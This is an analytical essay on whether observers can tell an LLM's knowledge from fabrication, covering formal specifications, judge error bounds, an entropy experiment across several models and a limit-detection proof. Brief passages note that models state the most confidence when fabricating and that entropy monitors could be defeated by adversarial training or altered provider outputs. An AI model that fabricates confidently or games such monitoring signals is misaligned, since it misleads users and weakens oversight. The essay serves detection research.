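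The second specification would be harder to test, because each response would need a coherence label and a provenance label. The closest thing to a measurement of coherence is Mason's calculation of how far the models' attention patterns split into separate clusters. The average was 2.3 for common facts, 2.8 for true but surprising ones, 8.1 for plausible lies and 12.4 for obvious lies. These differences are large, but a perfect label would require every plausible lie to score higher than every true response, and averages do not show that. Mason does not use this measurement in the main experiment.

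Provenance is a greater problem. The interface Mason proposes for real models can export per-token entropy, the probabilities of the chosen tokens, summaries of attention and pointers to retrieved documents. None of these directly shows whether the training data supported a claim. The judge in the specification relies on a "TrainingData" label that the interface does not supply. The main experiment relies mostly on entropy, which does not appear in the specification.

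## Stating the claim as a comparison of two runs

Mason and Anand's specifications test one judge on one lie. But the claim that an observer cannot tell knowledge from fabrication is about two situations that look alike, so specifying it requires comparing two runs of the model.

### Why one run is not enough

An ordinary property in TLA+ is true or false of a single run. For example, a run violates the property "every request gets a response" if it contains a request that never gets one. A system has a property only if all its runs do, so a single run that violates the property shows that the system lacks it. In the budget example, the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 was enough to show that the count could exceed its limit.

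Whether an observer can tell knowledge from fabrication depends on what other runs are possible, so a single run cannot show it. Suppose a model with no information about Marta Oldenkamp gives her birthday as "14 June". If a model that knows the date could give the same answer, an observer cannot be sure whether the date is known or invented. But if a model that knows the date always adds the year, the observer can tell from the missing year that the date is invented.

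*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on a whole set of runs. One of its examples is the requirement that a system's average response time over all runs be less than one second. One slow run is not enough to violate this requirement, because fast runs can bring the average down.

Their main examples come from computer security, where a program leaks a secret if an observer can learn something about the secret from the program's public output. They believe such leaks are "intrinsically tied to correlations between (not within) executions". Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) includes requirements about knowledge in the same class. For a language model, the public output is the response, and the secret is whether the response came from knowledge or fabrication.

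TLA+ cannot state a hyperproperty directly. Hillel Wayne explains in an essay that a TLA+ specification defines whether one sequence of states is a valid run and cannot refer to other runs.

### What an observer can rule out

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define an observer's view as the information available to that observer. They say an observer knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that would give the observer the same view.

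One of their examples is a general who sends a messenger across enemy territory to propose an attack at dawn. Until a reply comes, the general's view is the same whether the messenger arrived or the enemy captured him. The general therefore does not know that the message arrived, even if it did.

A judge who sees only the text "14 June" knows that the date is fabricated only if the model made it up in every possible run that produces this text. If the date comes from knowledge in some of those runs, the judge does not know, although a guess may be right.

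This definition assumes an observer who knows everything that follows from the view, however hard it is to work out. If such an observer cannot tell two situations apart, no real one can. A real observer may also fail to distinguish situations that the ideal one can, because it may miss a clue in the text. Halpern and Moses say that there is no single correct definition, and that for some purposes it makes more sense to count as known only the facts a machine has explicitly stored.

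The definition is also all-or-nothing. If even one in a million answers of "Leiden" is a lucky guess, then by this definition a judge who reads "Leiden" does not know that the model had support for it. Most people would still consider the answer very good evidence of that support.

Halpern and Moses extend the definition to groups that pool their information. A group can tell two situations apart if at least one member can. Ten judges who read the same response have no more information together than one of them has alone. If one judge asks the model the same question in a new conversation, the group also has the second answer.

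### Two copies side by side

*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) shows how to check many hyperproperties with the existing TLA+ tools. They specify a larger system made of two copies of the original, each with its own variables. One run of the larger system then contains two runs of the original, so a comparison between them becomes an ordinary property.

This technique, called self-composition, is older than their paper. Clarkson and Schneider had already proved that it works with k copies for any hyperproperty that k or fewer finite runs can refute. Lamport and Schneider extend it to requirements that some further run exist. They also show how to apply it to PharOS, a commercial real-time system whose designers wanted each agent's behaviour to be independent of scheduling. Their method removes the need for the extra variable that an earlier TLA+ proof about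 PharOS used to record the system's whole history.

In this illustration, which does not come from any of these papers, we ask two copies of a model about Oldenkamp's birthday. One learned the date in training and answers from that knowledge, while the other has no information about her and makes up a date.

```
CONSTANTS KnownTexts, InventedTexts
VARIABLES known, invented

Init == known = "" /\ invented = ""

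AnswerKnown ==
   known = "" /\ known' \in KnownTexts /\ invented' = invented
AnswerInvented ==
   invented = "" /\ invented' \in InventedTexts /\ known' = known
Next == AnswerKnown \/ AnswerInvented

NoMatch ==
   (known # "" /\ invented # "") => known # invented
```

The variables `known` and `invented` hold the two copies' responses, and empty quotation marks mean a copy has not answered yet. The symbol `\/` means "or", `#` means "does not equal", and `=>` means "implies". Each copy answers once, in either order. The invariant `NoMatch` requires the two responses to differ once both copies have answered.

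Suppose the knowing copy can answer "14 June" or "14 June 1941", and the fabricating copy can answer "14 June" or "3 May". Each variable has three possible values, which gives nine reachable states. Both copies have answered in four of these states, and in one of the four both answers are "14 June". TLC would report a path to that state as a counterexample to `NoMatch`. The path contains a run of the knowing copy and a run of the fabricating copy that produce the same text.

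`NoMatch` compares the responses only when both are complete. Lamport and Schneider explain that comparing two copies step by step can make a secure system appear to leak information because the copies take their steps at different times. Timing is sometimes a real clue, for example if a model takes longer when it searches for documents, but an observer who can measure that delay sees more than text.

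If the fabricating copy could answer "4 June" instead of "14 June", the two lists would have no text in common and `NoMatch` would hold. (To confirm this, the user would have to turn off TLC's deadlock check, which would otherwise stop the search once both copies have answered and neither can take another step.) TLC's result therefore follows from the lists the author chose, just as the results of the published specifications follow from their labels. TLC would be more useful if the copies produced their responses through many steps and the author could not easily list them by hand.

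### Every possible judge

When the two copies produce the same text, every judge who sees only that text makes a mistake in at least one case. To state this in TLA+, we can treat a judge as a function that gives each text the value true (accept it as knowledge) or false (reject it as fabrication):

```
Texts == KnownTexts \union InventedTexts
Judges == [Texts -> BOOLEAN]

Perfect(j) ==
   /\ \A t \in KnownTexts: j[t]
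   /\ \A t \in InventedTexts: ~j[t]

NoPerfectJudge == \A j \in Judges: ~Perfect(j)
```

Here `\A` means "for all" and `~` means "not". With three possible texts and two verdicts for each, there are 2³ = 8 judges:

| "14 June" | "14 June 1941" | "3 May" | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Accept | Accepts both fabrications |
| Accept | Accept | Reject | Accepts the fabricated "14 June" |
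| Accept | Reject | Accept | Accepts both fabrications and rejects the known "14 June 1941" |
| Accept | Reject | Reject | Accepts the fabricated "14 June" and rejects the known "14 June 1941" |
| Reject | Accept | Accept | Rejects the known "14 June" and accepts the fabricated "3 May" |
| Reject | Accept | Reject | Rejects the known "14 June" |
| Reject | Reject | Accept | Rejects both known answers and accepts the fabricated "3 May" |
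| Reject | Reject | Reject | Rejects both known answers |

All eight judges make at least one mistake, so no choice of judge avoids the error here. In Mason and Anand's first specification, a different judge could avoid it.

The same reasoning shows that, for any number of texts, a perfect text-only judge exists if and only if no text can come from both knowledge and fabrication. A perfect judge would have to both accept and reject any text that could come from both. If there is no such text, a judge that accepts every text in `KnownTexts` and rejects the rest is perfect. When the judge also sees the question, the condition applies to the question and response together.

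The condition is about whether a perfect judge exists, not whether anyone could build one. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, so nobody could write out the list of known texts.

Most real models fail the condition simply because they give every token a probability above zero. When a program samples from those probabilities, even a model with no information has some chance of producing any correct answer. This rules out a perfect judge, but the chance may be so small that nobody will ever see it happen. For example, a model that chooses each digit at random has a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of guessing a particular 40-digit number.

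A stronger claim is that no response ever reveals its origin. Generalized noninterference, a security requirement that both pairs of researchers discuss, expresses this idea by requiring that for any two runs there be a third with the public output of one and the secret of the other. If a language model sometimes answers from knowledge and sometimes fabricates, the requirement means that every text it can produce can come from either source. The birthday example does not meet this requirement, because only the fabricating copy produces "3 May" and only the knowing copy produces "14 June 1941".

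Both claims about concealment can be true of a specification but false of the real system it describes. Specifications often allow more behaviour than the real system has. This is harmless for an ordinary property, because if every run the specification allows has the property, so does every run of the real system. Clarkson and Schneider show why this reasoning can fail for secrets. A program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit can produce the same outputs whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, every remaining run was possible before, but the program now always reveals the secret.

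The same can happen with a language model. The illustrative specification lets the fabricating copy answer "14 June", but if training stopped a real model from ever stating a date without support, that run could not occur and a perfect judge might exist. An impossibility result therefore has to show that the real model can produce the matching texts, not just that the specification allows them.

### How often the best judge is wrong

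These specifications show whether two texts can match, but not how often they do. Lamport and Schneider exclude hyperproperties that involve the probability of a system's behaviour, because they require a probability measure on its runs. The best judge's error rate therefore has to be calculated separately.

Let K(t) be the probability of text t when the model answers from knowledge, and F(t) its probability when the model fabricates. Assume that the two cases are equally common. If a judge accepts the texts in a set A and rejects all others, and K(A) and F(A) are the total probabilities of those texts, the judge's error rate is

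½(1 − K(A)) + ½F(A) = ½ − ½(K(A) − F(A))

The judge can minimize this by accepting exactly those texts that are more probable under knowledge than under fabrication. The largest possible value of K(A) − F(A) is the total variation distance, TV, which is the distance D introduced earlier:

TV = ½ Σ |K(t) − F(t)|

The factor of ½ appears because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The total amount by which K is larger on some texts must equal the total amount by which F is larger on the others. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

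(1 − TV)/2

Suppose that 20% of known answers and 60% of fabrications are hedged, as in the earlier example of stacked judges. If wording is the only clue, TV is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 and the lowest error rate is 30%. The best judge accepts plain answers and rejects hedged ones, so it wrongly rejects 20% of known answers and wrongly accepts 40% of fabrications.

A judge who reads the complete text may do better, because dates, names and sentence structure can contain more clues. Ignoring part of the text can never increase TV, so TV for the complete texts is at least 0.4 in this example.

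Repeating the question can also help the judge. If the judge sees three answers, and the model chooses the wording of each independently with the same probabilities, TV rises to 0.544 and the lowest error rate falls to 22.8%. But if knowledge and fabrication produced exactly the same distribution of texts, the error rate would stay at 50% for any number of independent answers. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a corresponding security requirement, probabilistic noninterference, under which the secret has no effect on the probability of any public output.

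Even for the same text, these error rates depend on what the judge knows about the world. Suppose a model always gives Oldenkamp's birthday correctly when it knows the date, and otherwise picks one of 365 dates at random. A judge who knows that her birthday is 14 June can accept that date and reject all others. For this judge, TV is 364/365 and the lowest error rate is about 0.14%. If a judge instead considers every birthday equally likely, a known answer and a guess are both equally likely to be any date, so TV is zero and the judge can do no better than chance.

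A judge who knows nothing about Oldenkamp can still benefit from a model's habits. If the model gives 1 January in half its guesses and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining dates, the judge can reject 1 January and accept every other date, which lowers the error rate to about 25%. The judge needs to know about the habit, which someone can discover by asking the model about people it has no information on.

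The formula changes when knowledge and fabrication are not equally common. Suppose that 10% of answers are fabrications, with the same hedging rates as before. Rejecting every hedged answer would give an error rate of 22%, but accepting every answer would give 10%, the lowest possible. Hedging is still useful for deciding which answers to check, because 25% of hedged answers would be fabrications.

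### What measurement has to supply

The proofs of the condition for a perfect judge and the formula for the lowest error rate don't establish how often a real model produces the same text from knowledge and from fabrication. Researchers could run a version of the two-copy comparison by training one copy of a model on documents that include a person's birthday and another on the same documents with the birthday removed, then asking both copies the same question thousands of times.

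A single match between a supported answer and a fabricated one would rule out a perfect judge for that question. Finding no match would not prove that a perfect judge exists, because the sample could miss a rare match. For short answers such as dates, the researchers could also estimate TV directly by counting how often each text appears. Counting would reveal little for long responses, because they rarely repeat word for word.

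For long responses, researchers can instead test particular judges. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a large, balanced sample of new responses, the formula implies that TV is at least about 0.4. If a judge does no better than chance, TV may still be above zero, because another judge might notice something this one missed.

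## The four-model experiment on confidence and entropy

Mason and Anand tested four language models on questions with and without answers to see which signals distinguish fabrication from knowledge. They report that the models stated the most confidence when fabricating, and that per-token entropy was a better guide to fabrication than length or any other feature of the text. Their results give some support for checking high-entropy responses first, but also suggest that text carries more information than Mason and Anand claim.

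### Questions, models and grading

The experiment used 200 questions, half of them answerable:

| Type of question | Number | Answerable? |
|---|---:|---|
| Geography, science, history and mathematics | 80 | Yes |
| True but surprising facts, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings | 20 | Yes |
| Invented people and papers | 25 | No |
| Invented historical events | 25 | No |
| Future events, private facts and impossible questions | 25 | No |
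| Invented citations | 25 | No |

Mason and Anand put every question to four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo-3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) and collected 800 responses. A model succeeded if it answered an answerable question correctly or abstained from an unanswerable one.

The first automatic grader searched each response for the expected answer and for common refusal phrases. It was only 68.8% accurate. For example, it did not recognize "not a real syndrome" as a rejection of the question. The replacement used stricter rules for questions with definite answers, and Qwen3 4B graded unclear cases and responses to unanswerable questions. A response that hedged and then fabricated counted as wrong.

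Mason then graded a blinded random sample of 80 responses and agreed with the automatic grade on 75 of them, or 93.8%. Of the other five, the automatic grade was too generous in two and too strict in three. This result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 86% to 97%. The automatic grader was one of the four models under test, so it graded some of its own responses.

### Stated confidence

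To measure stated confidence, Mason and Anand asked the models "How confident are you in this answer?" The models expressed moderate confidence in correct answers and high confidence in plausible fabrications, such as descriptions of a made-up syndrome. As a predictor of accuracy, stated confidence had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, depending on the model. Mason and Anand do not give the rating scale or each model's result.

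An AUC below 0.5 means the score ranks cases in the wrong order more often than in the right one. Suppose a model states 60% and 80% confidence in two correct answers, and 70% and 95% in two fabrications. Of the four pairs of a correct answer and a fabrication, the correct answer has the higher confidence in only one (80% against 70%), so the AUC is 0.25. A judge who instead trusts the less confident answer will be right in the other three pairs, for an AUC of 0.75.

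Reversing the order in the same way turns the reported range for stated confidence from 0.28–0.36 into 0.64–0.72. Stated confidence is text, so a text-only judge can use it. Even the low end is slightly above the 0.63 for response length. The high end is above 0.70, the best result Mason and Anand report for any combination of text features, and not far below their result for entropy. The comparison is rough because they do not specify whether they measured confidence on the same 200 questions.

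To use stated confidence, a judge has to know in advance that the model is more confident when it is wrong, and can learn this only by comparing the model's stated confidence with graded answers. All four models showed this pattern, but another model might be more confident when it is right, and reversing its confidence would make the judge worse than chance.

Mason and Anand attribute the pattern to how models learn. A model trained to produce coherent text can invent a smooth, confident account, while recalling an obscure fact may involve more hesitation. They also claim that no training signal would lead a text-only model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. This is too strong, because developers can grade a model's answers to questions with known answers and reward it for stating confidence that fits the grades.

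### From two tokens to a score

Per-token entropy gives one number for each step of generation, so a judge needs a way to summarize it for a whole response. Suppose a model gives Marta Oldenkamp's birthday in two tokens, "June" and "14":

| Step | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---:|
| Month | June 50%, May 50% | 1 bit |
| Day | 14 at 90%, 15 at 10% | 0.47 bits |

Mason and Anand calculated the mean entropy (0.73 bits), the peak entropy (1 bit), the standard deviation, and the number of unusually high values.

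A long response can have low mean entropy even when it contains a guess. Choosing evenly among 365 dates involves about 8.5 bits of entropy in total. If the response has 40 tokens and the model is certain of every token outside the date, the mean is only 0.21 bits. The peak entropy, which occurs where the model picks the date, is still high.

Across the four models, entropy separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUC of 0.757. That is a different task from separating correct answers from fabrications. The models succeeded on 75.8% of the 800 responses, which leaves about 194 failures. Even if every failure was a fabricated answer to an unanswerable question, the models handled at least 206 of the 400 unanswerable cases correctly, so more than half of the cases that entropy was supposed to pick out were not fabrications.

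A judge could also do well on this measure by reading the question. Twenty-five of the unanswerable questions concern future events, private facts or impossible requests, such as what is in the next room. Another 25 concern historical events that Mason and Anand class as obvious inventions. A judge who recognized those 50 and ranked all the other questions equally would have an AUC of 0.75, almost the same as entropy's. Unlike a program that reads entropy, this judge would need some knowledge of history, but it is still a natural text-only baseline, and Mason and Anand did not test it.

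They found that the same questions tended to produce high entropy in all four models, with an average rank correlation of 0.762. They conclude that the signal depends more on the question than on the peculiarities of one model. That is reasonable, but the correlation is also consistent with entropy mostly reflecting the type of question.

### High entropy or low entropy?

Mason and Anand describe fabrications as low in entropy in some parts of their paper and high in others. In their background discussion, they write that a fabricating model often has high confidence and low entropy. The caption to their chart of answerable and unanswerable questions also gives fabrications the lower entropy. But in their example traces, a known fact has a mean entropy of about 0.13 and a plausible fabrication has high entropy.

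The paper reports that the entropy signal "inverts" for citations, which makes sense only if high entropy is the usual warning sign. Fabricated citations had low entropy because a model can fluently produce something in the format of "Smith et al., 2024" without recalling a real paper. Real citations had higher entropy because the model had to produce specific details. A judge who treats high entropy as suspicious would check the real citations first.

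Both descriptions might be accurate if they refer to different groups of responses. Many responses to unanswerable questions were refusals, and a model that has learned a standard refusal can produce it with low entropy. Responses to unanswerable questions could then have lower entropy on average even though fabrications had higher entropy. The direction matters because a judge who used the signal the wrong way round would have an AUC of 0.243.

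Mason and Anand also warn that entropy cannot separate a confident "I don't know" from a confident fact, and that it will become less useful as models learn to abstain. Confident refusals do reduce the AUC in their test, which counts every response to an unanswerable question as a case to detect. They are less of a problem for finding fabrications, because facts and appropriate refusals are both acceptable, and a reader can tell a refusal from an answer by its words.

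Confident fabrications are a more serious problem. If a model's training data repeatedly gave the wrong year for Oldenkamp's Delft Medal, the model could repeat that error with very low entropy.

### What a checking budget buys

Mason and Anand also measured how much each signal helps a supervisor who can check only 10%, 20% or 30% of responses. This test is closer to practical use than the AUC because it counts actual errors. Each judge selects the most suspicious responses for a full check, and the system replaces any fabrications it finds with an abstention. The random and perfect rows below are calculated from the 75.8% success rate without checking, assuming that checking a response corrects any error in it.

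| How the judge selects responses | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfectly (calculated) | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

On the same assumption, a supervisor who checks 80 responses finds about 47 errors by selecting for entropy, 27 by selecting for length and 19 by selecting at random. Entropy is clearly useful here, but far from perfect.

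Its advantage over length is between 2.5 and 3.9 percentage points, or about 20 to 31 responses out of 800. Mason and Anand give no error margins. Since each question appears four times, once for each model, a difference of 20 responses could come from as few as five questions. Grading errors on about 6% of responses could also change the difference, though less so if they affected both judges equally.

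The comparison with length may also be unfair. Mason and Anand write in an appendix that they balanced the test set so that correct and incorrect responses within each category had similar lengths. If fabrications normally averaged 80 words and correct answers 40, choosing questions for which both averaged 60 would remove most of the clue that the length judge depends on. Length could still help to separate one category from another, but this experiment probably understates how useful it would be on ordinary responses.

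Length is also the only text feature in the table. A stronger text-only judge could combine it with reversed stated confidence, hedging and the wording of the question. Entropy was better than length on this test set, but that does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that entropy beat "all text baselines" at every budget.

The judge with a citation lookup did slightly worse than entropy alone at the 10% budget and 1.6 points better at 30%. The lookup checks whether a cited source exists, so it uses information from outside the model. Adding the same lookup to the length judge would have shown how much of the final accuracy depends on entropy, but Mason and Anand do not report that result.

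### Five more models

Mason and Anand repeated the entropy test on five more models through a commercial API: DeepSeek-V3 (the largest, with 671 billion parameters), Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3n. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step, so they could calculate only a lower bound on the full entropy.

The AUC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. The best result is good, but the worst is barely above the 0.63 that response length achieved in the main experiment. Peak entropy worked better than mean entropy for the mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so a judge may need a different summary of entropy for each type of model.

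Entropy on the same questions also correlated less between models, at 0.36 compared with 0.762 among the original four. Mason and Anand attribute this to the greater variety of models and the limit of five tokens. Their explanation may be right, but it weakens their conclusion that the signal is a general property of the architecture. A threshold that works on one model may fail on another, and Mason and Anand advise developers to set thresholds using graded examples from their own field.

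### The proposal to export entropy

Mason and Anand propose a "tensor interface" through which providers would return per-token entropy, log-probabilities, summaries of attention and pointers to retrieved documents along with the text of each response. The model already calculates most of this, so the overhead is small, about 2.4% for entropy alone and 7.1% for the full set of signals from the model.

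They base the proposal on three design principles:

- **State exteriority:** the model should receive information about the world when it answers, from sources with a verifiable origin.
- **Verification independence:** the signal for checking a response should come from a channel that the model cannot manipulate by getting better at its main task.
- **Provenance binding:** every claim should carry a structured pointer to a source that someone can check.

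The paper presents state exteriority as the way around its first theorem and verification independence as the way around its second. Provenance binding makes certain errors, such as false citations, easier to find. The paper treats these principles as necessary but not sufficient for honesty. Its experiment mainly tests entropy as an independent signal, and tests provenance only on citations.

Exporting entropy cannot overcome the limit in the first theorem, which assumes that the model's policy is the same whether or not Dr. Yamamoto's study exists. The policy determines the probability of every token, so the entropy and the log-probabilities are the same in both cases.

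State exteriority gets around the theorem the same way retrieval can, by changing what the model receives. It works even if the user sees only text.

Entropy is useful for a different comparison, between a model that has information and one that is guessing. Both might answer "March" when asked for a birth month, the first with an entropy of 0.24 bits and the second with 2 bits. The best judge who sees both the text and the entropy never has a higher average error rate than the best judge who sees only the text, and may have a lower one. A lower average error rate is a benefit, but it does not get around the theorem.

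Entropy is also difficult to use against the second theorem, which concerns rewards during training. A supervisor would have to include entropy in the reward, for instance by penalizing high-entropy answers. The model could then improve its score by abstaining when it lacks information, or by fabricating with more concentrated probabilities. Once developers train on entropy, it is no longer independent of training. Mason and Anand avoided this problem in their experiment by not retraining the models.

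### Can a model fake low entropy?

Mason and Anand argue that entropy is harder to fake than text because the same probabilities determine both a model's entropy and its words. They write that a model cannot learn, under standard training, to have low entropy while producing wrong tokens. Their own results contradict this, since the fabricated citations had low entropy.

Entropy can also change without any change in the words. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the program always picks the more probable one. A developer could multiply the model's final scores for all tokens by ten before converting them to probabilities. The probabilities would become about 98.3% and 1.7%, and the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.12 bits. The program would still pick the same token, so the model's accuracy would not change.

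There is still good reason to expect entropy to track accuracy to some extent, because initial training discourages unjustified certainty about the training text. The penalty at each step is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the less likely token in the example was the right one, the penalty is 1.3 bits for a model that gave it 40% and 5.9 bits for a model that gave it 1.7%. Later training on human ratings or task results may not include this penalty.

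Mason and Anand acknowledge that adversarial training might defeat their interface, since a developer could reward a model directly for producing low entropy when it fabricates. They leave open how reliable the signal would then be. They point to research showing that attackers can exploit a model's internal signals, and recommend entropy as one check among several. A provider that controls the interface could also return altered numbers to an outside auditor.

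### Which providers return log-probabilities

Mason and Anand warn that providers are exporting less information as models improve. Documentation for several leading models supports this. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as the company's most capable model, does not return log-probabilities. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, access depends on whether the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

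Partial access to a model's token probabilities may not be enough to calculate entropy. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 models could get the log-probability of each chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed. The chosen token's probability alone does not determine the entropy. If that probability is 25%, the entropy is 0.81 bits when one other token has the remaining 75%, and 2 bits when three others have 25% each.

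Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Dong (2025) presented them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Log-probabilities also worked at first on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, but then requests for them began to fail, according to a developer in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none. The reply was that this was intentional for all 3.X models.

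Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface, but its Chinese-language guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field in responses as always empty. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists four settings that do not work when its model reasons. Log-probabilities are not among them, which is only weak evidence that they are available.

Anyone who runs a model with publicly available parameters can calculate its entropy in full, as Mason and Anand did for their four models. The provider of a closed model could instead return a single risk score for each response. Users could then decide which answers to check, but they could not verify how the provider calculated the score.

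Reasoning models raise a further difficulty that the main experiment did not cover. Suppose a model guesses Oldenkamp's birthday during hidden reasoning and then copies "14 June" into its answer. The entropy may be high when the model guesses the date and close to zero when it copies it. Log-probabilities for the final answer alone would make the guess look like a known fact.

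## Detecting fabrication from true examples alone

Mason and Anand's supervisor fails because checking takes too many resources. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that has unlimited time and computing power and can find out whether a model is able to output any given statement. They prove that if the detector learns about the world only from examples of true statements, it often cannot tell whether the model ever outputs a false one.

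Their theorem applies only to false statements, so it covers the wrong year for Marta Oldenkamp's medal but not her birthday, which the model invented and happened to get right.

### The rules of the game

In the proof, a world is a set of statements, namely those that are true in it. Karbasi and colleagues call these sets "languages", a term from the study of grammar. An adversary plays against the detector as follows:

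1. The adversary picks the real world, K, from a collection of candidate worlds that the detector knows. The collection can be infinite, as long as the worlds can be numbered.
2. The adversary picks a set G, which contains every statement the model can output.
3. The adversary lists the statements in K one at a time, in any order and with repeats if it likes. Every true statement has to appear eventually, and no false one may appear.
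4. After each example, the detector gives a verdict. The correct verdict is "inside" if everything in G is true (G ⊆ K), and "outside" if G contains a falsehood.

Between examples, the detector can make a finite number of queries, each checking whether a statement is true in a particular candidate world or whether a statement belongs to G. It gets no feedback on whether its verdicts are right.

The detector succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on every verdict is correct. It must do this for every K, G and order of examples the adversary could choose. This is called detection in the limit.

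### At most one false statement

Suppose the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and either all are true or exactly one is false. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) uses the same example with integers in place of statements. Suppose also that the model can output every statement. The correct verdict is then "inside" if all are true and "outside" if one is false.

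The adversary can defeat any detector with this strategy:

1. Hold back statement 1 and list the others in order until the detector's verdict is "outside".
2. Reveal statement 1, then hold back the lowest-numbered statement that has not yet appeared.
3. List the others until the verdict is "outside" again, reveal the missing statement, and repeat.

For example, a detector might treat a statement as false once three higher-numbered statements have appeared without it:

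| New examples | Held back | Verdict | Adversary's next move |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 1 | Inside | List 4 |
| 4 | 1 | Outside | Reveal 1 |
| 1 | 5 | Inside | List 6, 7 and 8 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 5 | Outside | Reveal 5 |
| 5 | 9 | Inside | List 10, 11 and 12 |

A detector could wait for a thousand higher-numbered statements, but the adversary would wait too. If the detector eventually stops giving the verdict "outside", the adversary never reveals the statement it is holding back. That statement is then false, and the detector's verdict wrongly stays at "inside" forever. If the detector keeps returning to "outside", the adversary eventually reveals every statement. All of them are then true, so the detector has wrongly given the verdict "outside" infinitely many times.

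This strategy works even if the detector knows from the start that the model can output everything. Access to the model's parameters or per-token entropy would not help the detector, because the adversary chooses G without regard to K, so the model contains no information about which world is real. Like the two-worlds argument, this one leaves out that a real model's training data come from the world.

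The strategy also depends on the adversary's freedom to choose the order. If the examples had to appear in numerical order, a skipped number would immediately expose the false statement. Similarly, people who know that an official software register is complete can conclude that a package missing from it is not available there, without a list of non-existent packages.

### Gold's problem and Angluin's condition

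The game comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 model of how a learner could acquire a language from examples. As Charikar and colleagues explain, Gold was thinking partly of children, who hear mostly valid sentences and are rarely corrected when they say invalid ones. His learner reads sentences from an unknown language and guesses after each one which language in a known collection it is reading. The learner identifies the collection in the limit if, for every language in the collection and every order of examples, its guesses eventually become right and stay right.

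Gold showed that this is impossible for many standard collections, including the regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study. The reason is that the learner sees only valid sentences. If it guesses a language that lacks some valid sentence, that sentence will eventually appear and reveal the mistake, but no example will ever contradict a guess that contains all the valid sentences and some invalid ones.

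Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. Every language L in the collection must have a finite set of sentences T, its "tell-tale", such that no language L′ in the collection satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

No smaller language within L contains the whole tell-tale T, so once the learner has seen every sentence in T, it can guess L without the risk that the real language is a smaller one inside L.

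The world in which all the numbered statements are true has no tell-tale, because any finite set of statements omits some statement n, and the world in which only n is false contains the whole set. If we remove the all-true world from the collection, identification becomes easy. The learner can guess that the false statement is the lowest-numbered one it has not seen. If statement 7 is false, the guess settles on 7 once statements 1 to 6 have all appeared.

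Any finite collection of worlds also meets the condition. For each smaller world inside a given world, we can pick one statement that the smaller world lacks, and together these statements form the given world's tell-tale. The impossibility therefore arises only with infinitely many candidate worlds, and even then only for some collections.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate this with an unsuitable example. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they write that no detector exists when the candidate worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the greatest common divisor of the examples identifies the world. If K is the even numbers and the list begins 12, 18, 20, the greatest common divisor falls from 12 to 6 to 2 and stays there. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) uses the same calculation to show that a related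 family is identifiable.

The multiples meet Angluin's condition too. The tell-tale for the multiples of i is the single number i, because any candidate world that contains i also contains all its multiples. A detector can therefore catch a model that outputs multiples of 3 when the real world is the even numbers. It identifies K as the even numbers, checks whether 3 is in G, and returns "outside". The mistake affects only the illustration, not the proof of the theorem.

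According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), a learner that is a computer program needs some way to obtain tell-tales, beyond their mere existence. Karbasi and colleagues omit this condition when they restate Angluin's theorem, but the omission does not affect their own result, which converts one working program into another.

### Why detection is as hard as identification

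Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit is possible for a countable collection of worlds if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit.

One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. After each example, the identifier guesses a world. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements in a fixed numbering of all possible statements. If any of them is in G but false in the guessed world, the detector outputs "outside". Otherwise, it outputs "inside".

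After some point, the identifier always guesses K. If the model outputs only truths, the detector then finds no statement in G that is outside K, so every later verdict is "inside". If G contains a falsehood, that falsehood has some number in the list, say 5,000. Once the detector has reached step 5,000 and the guess has settled on K, every verdict is "outside".

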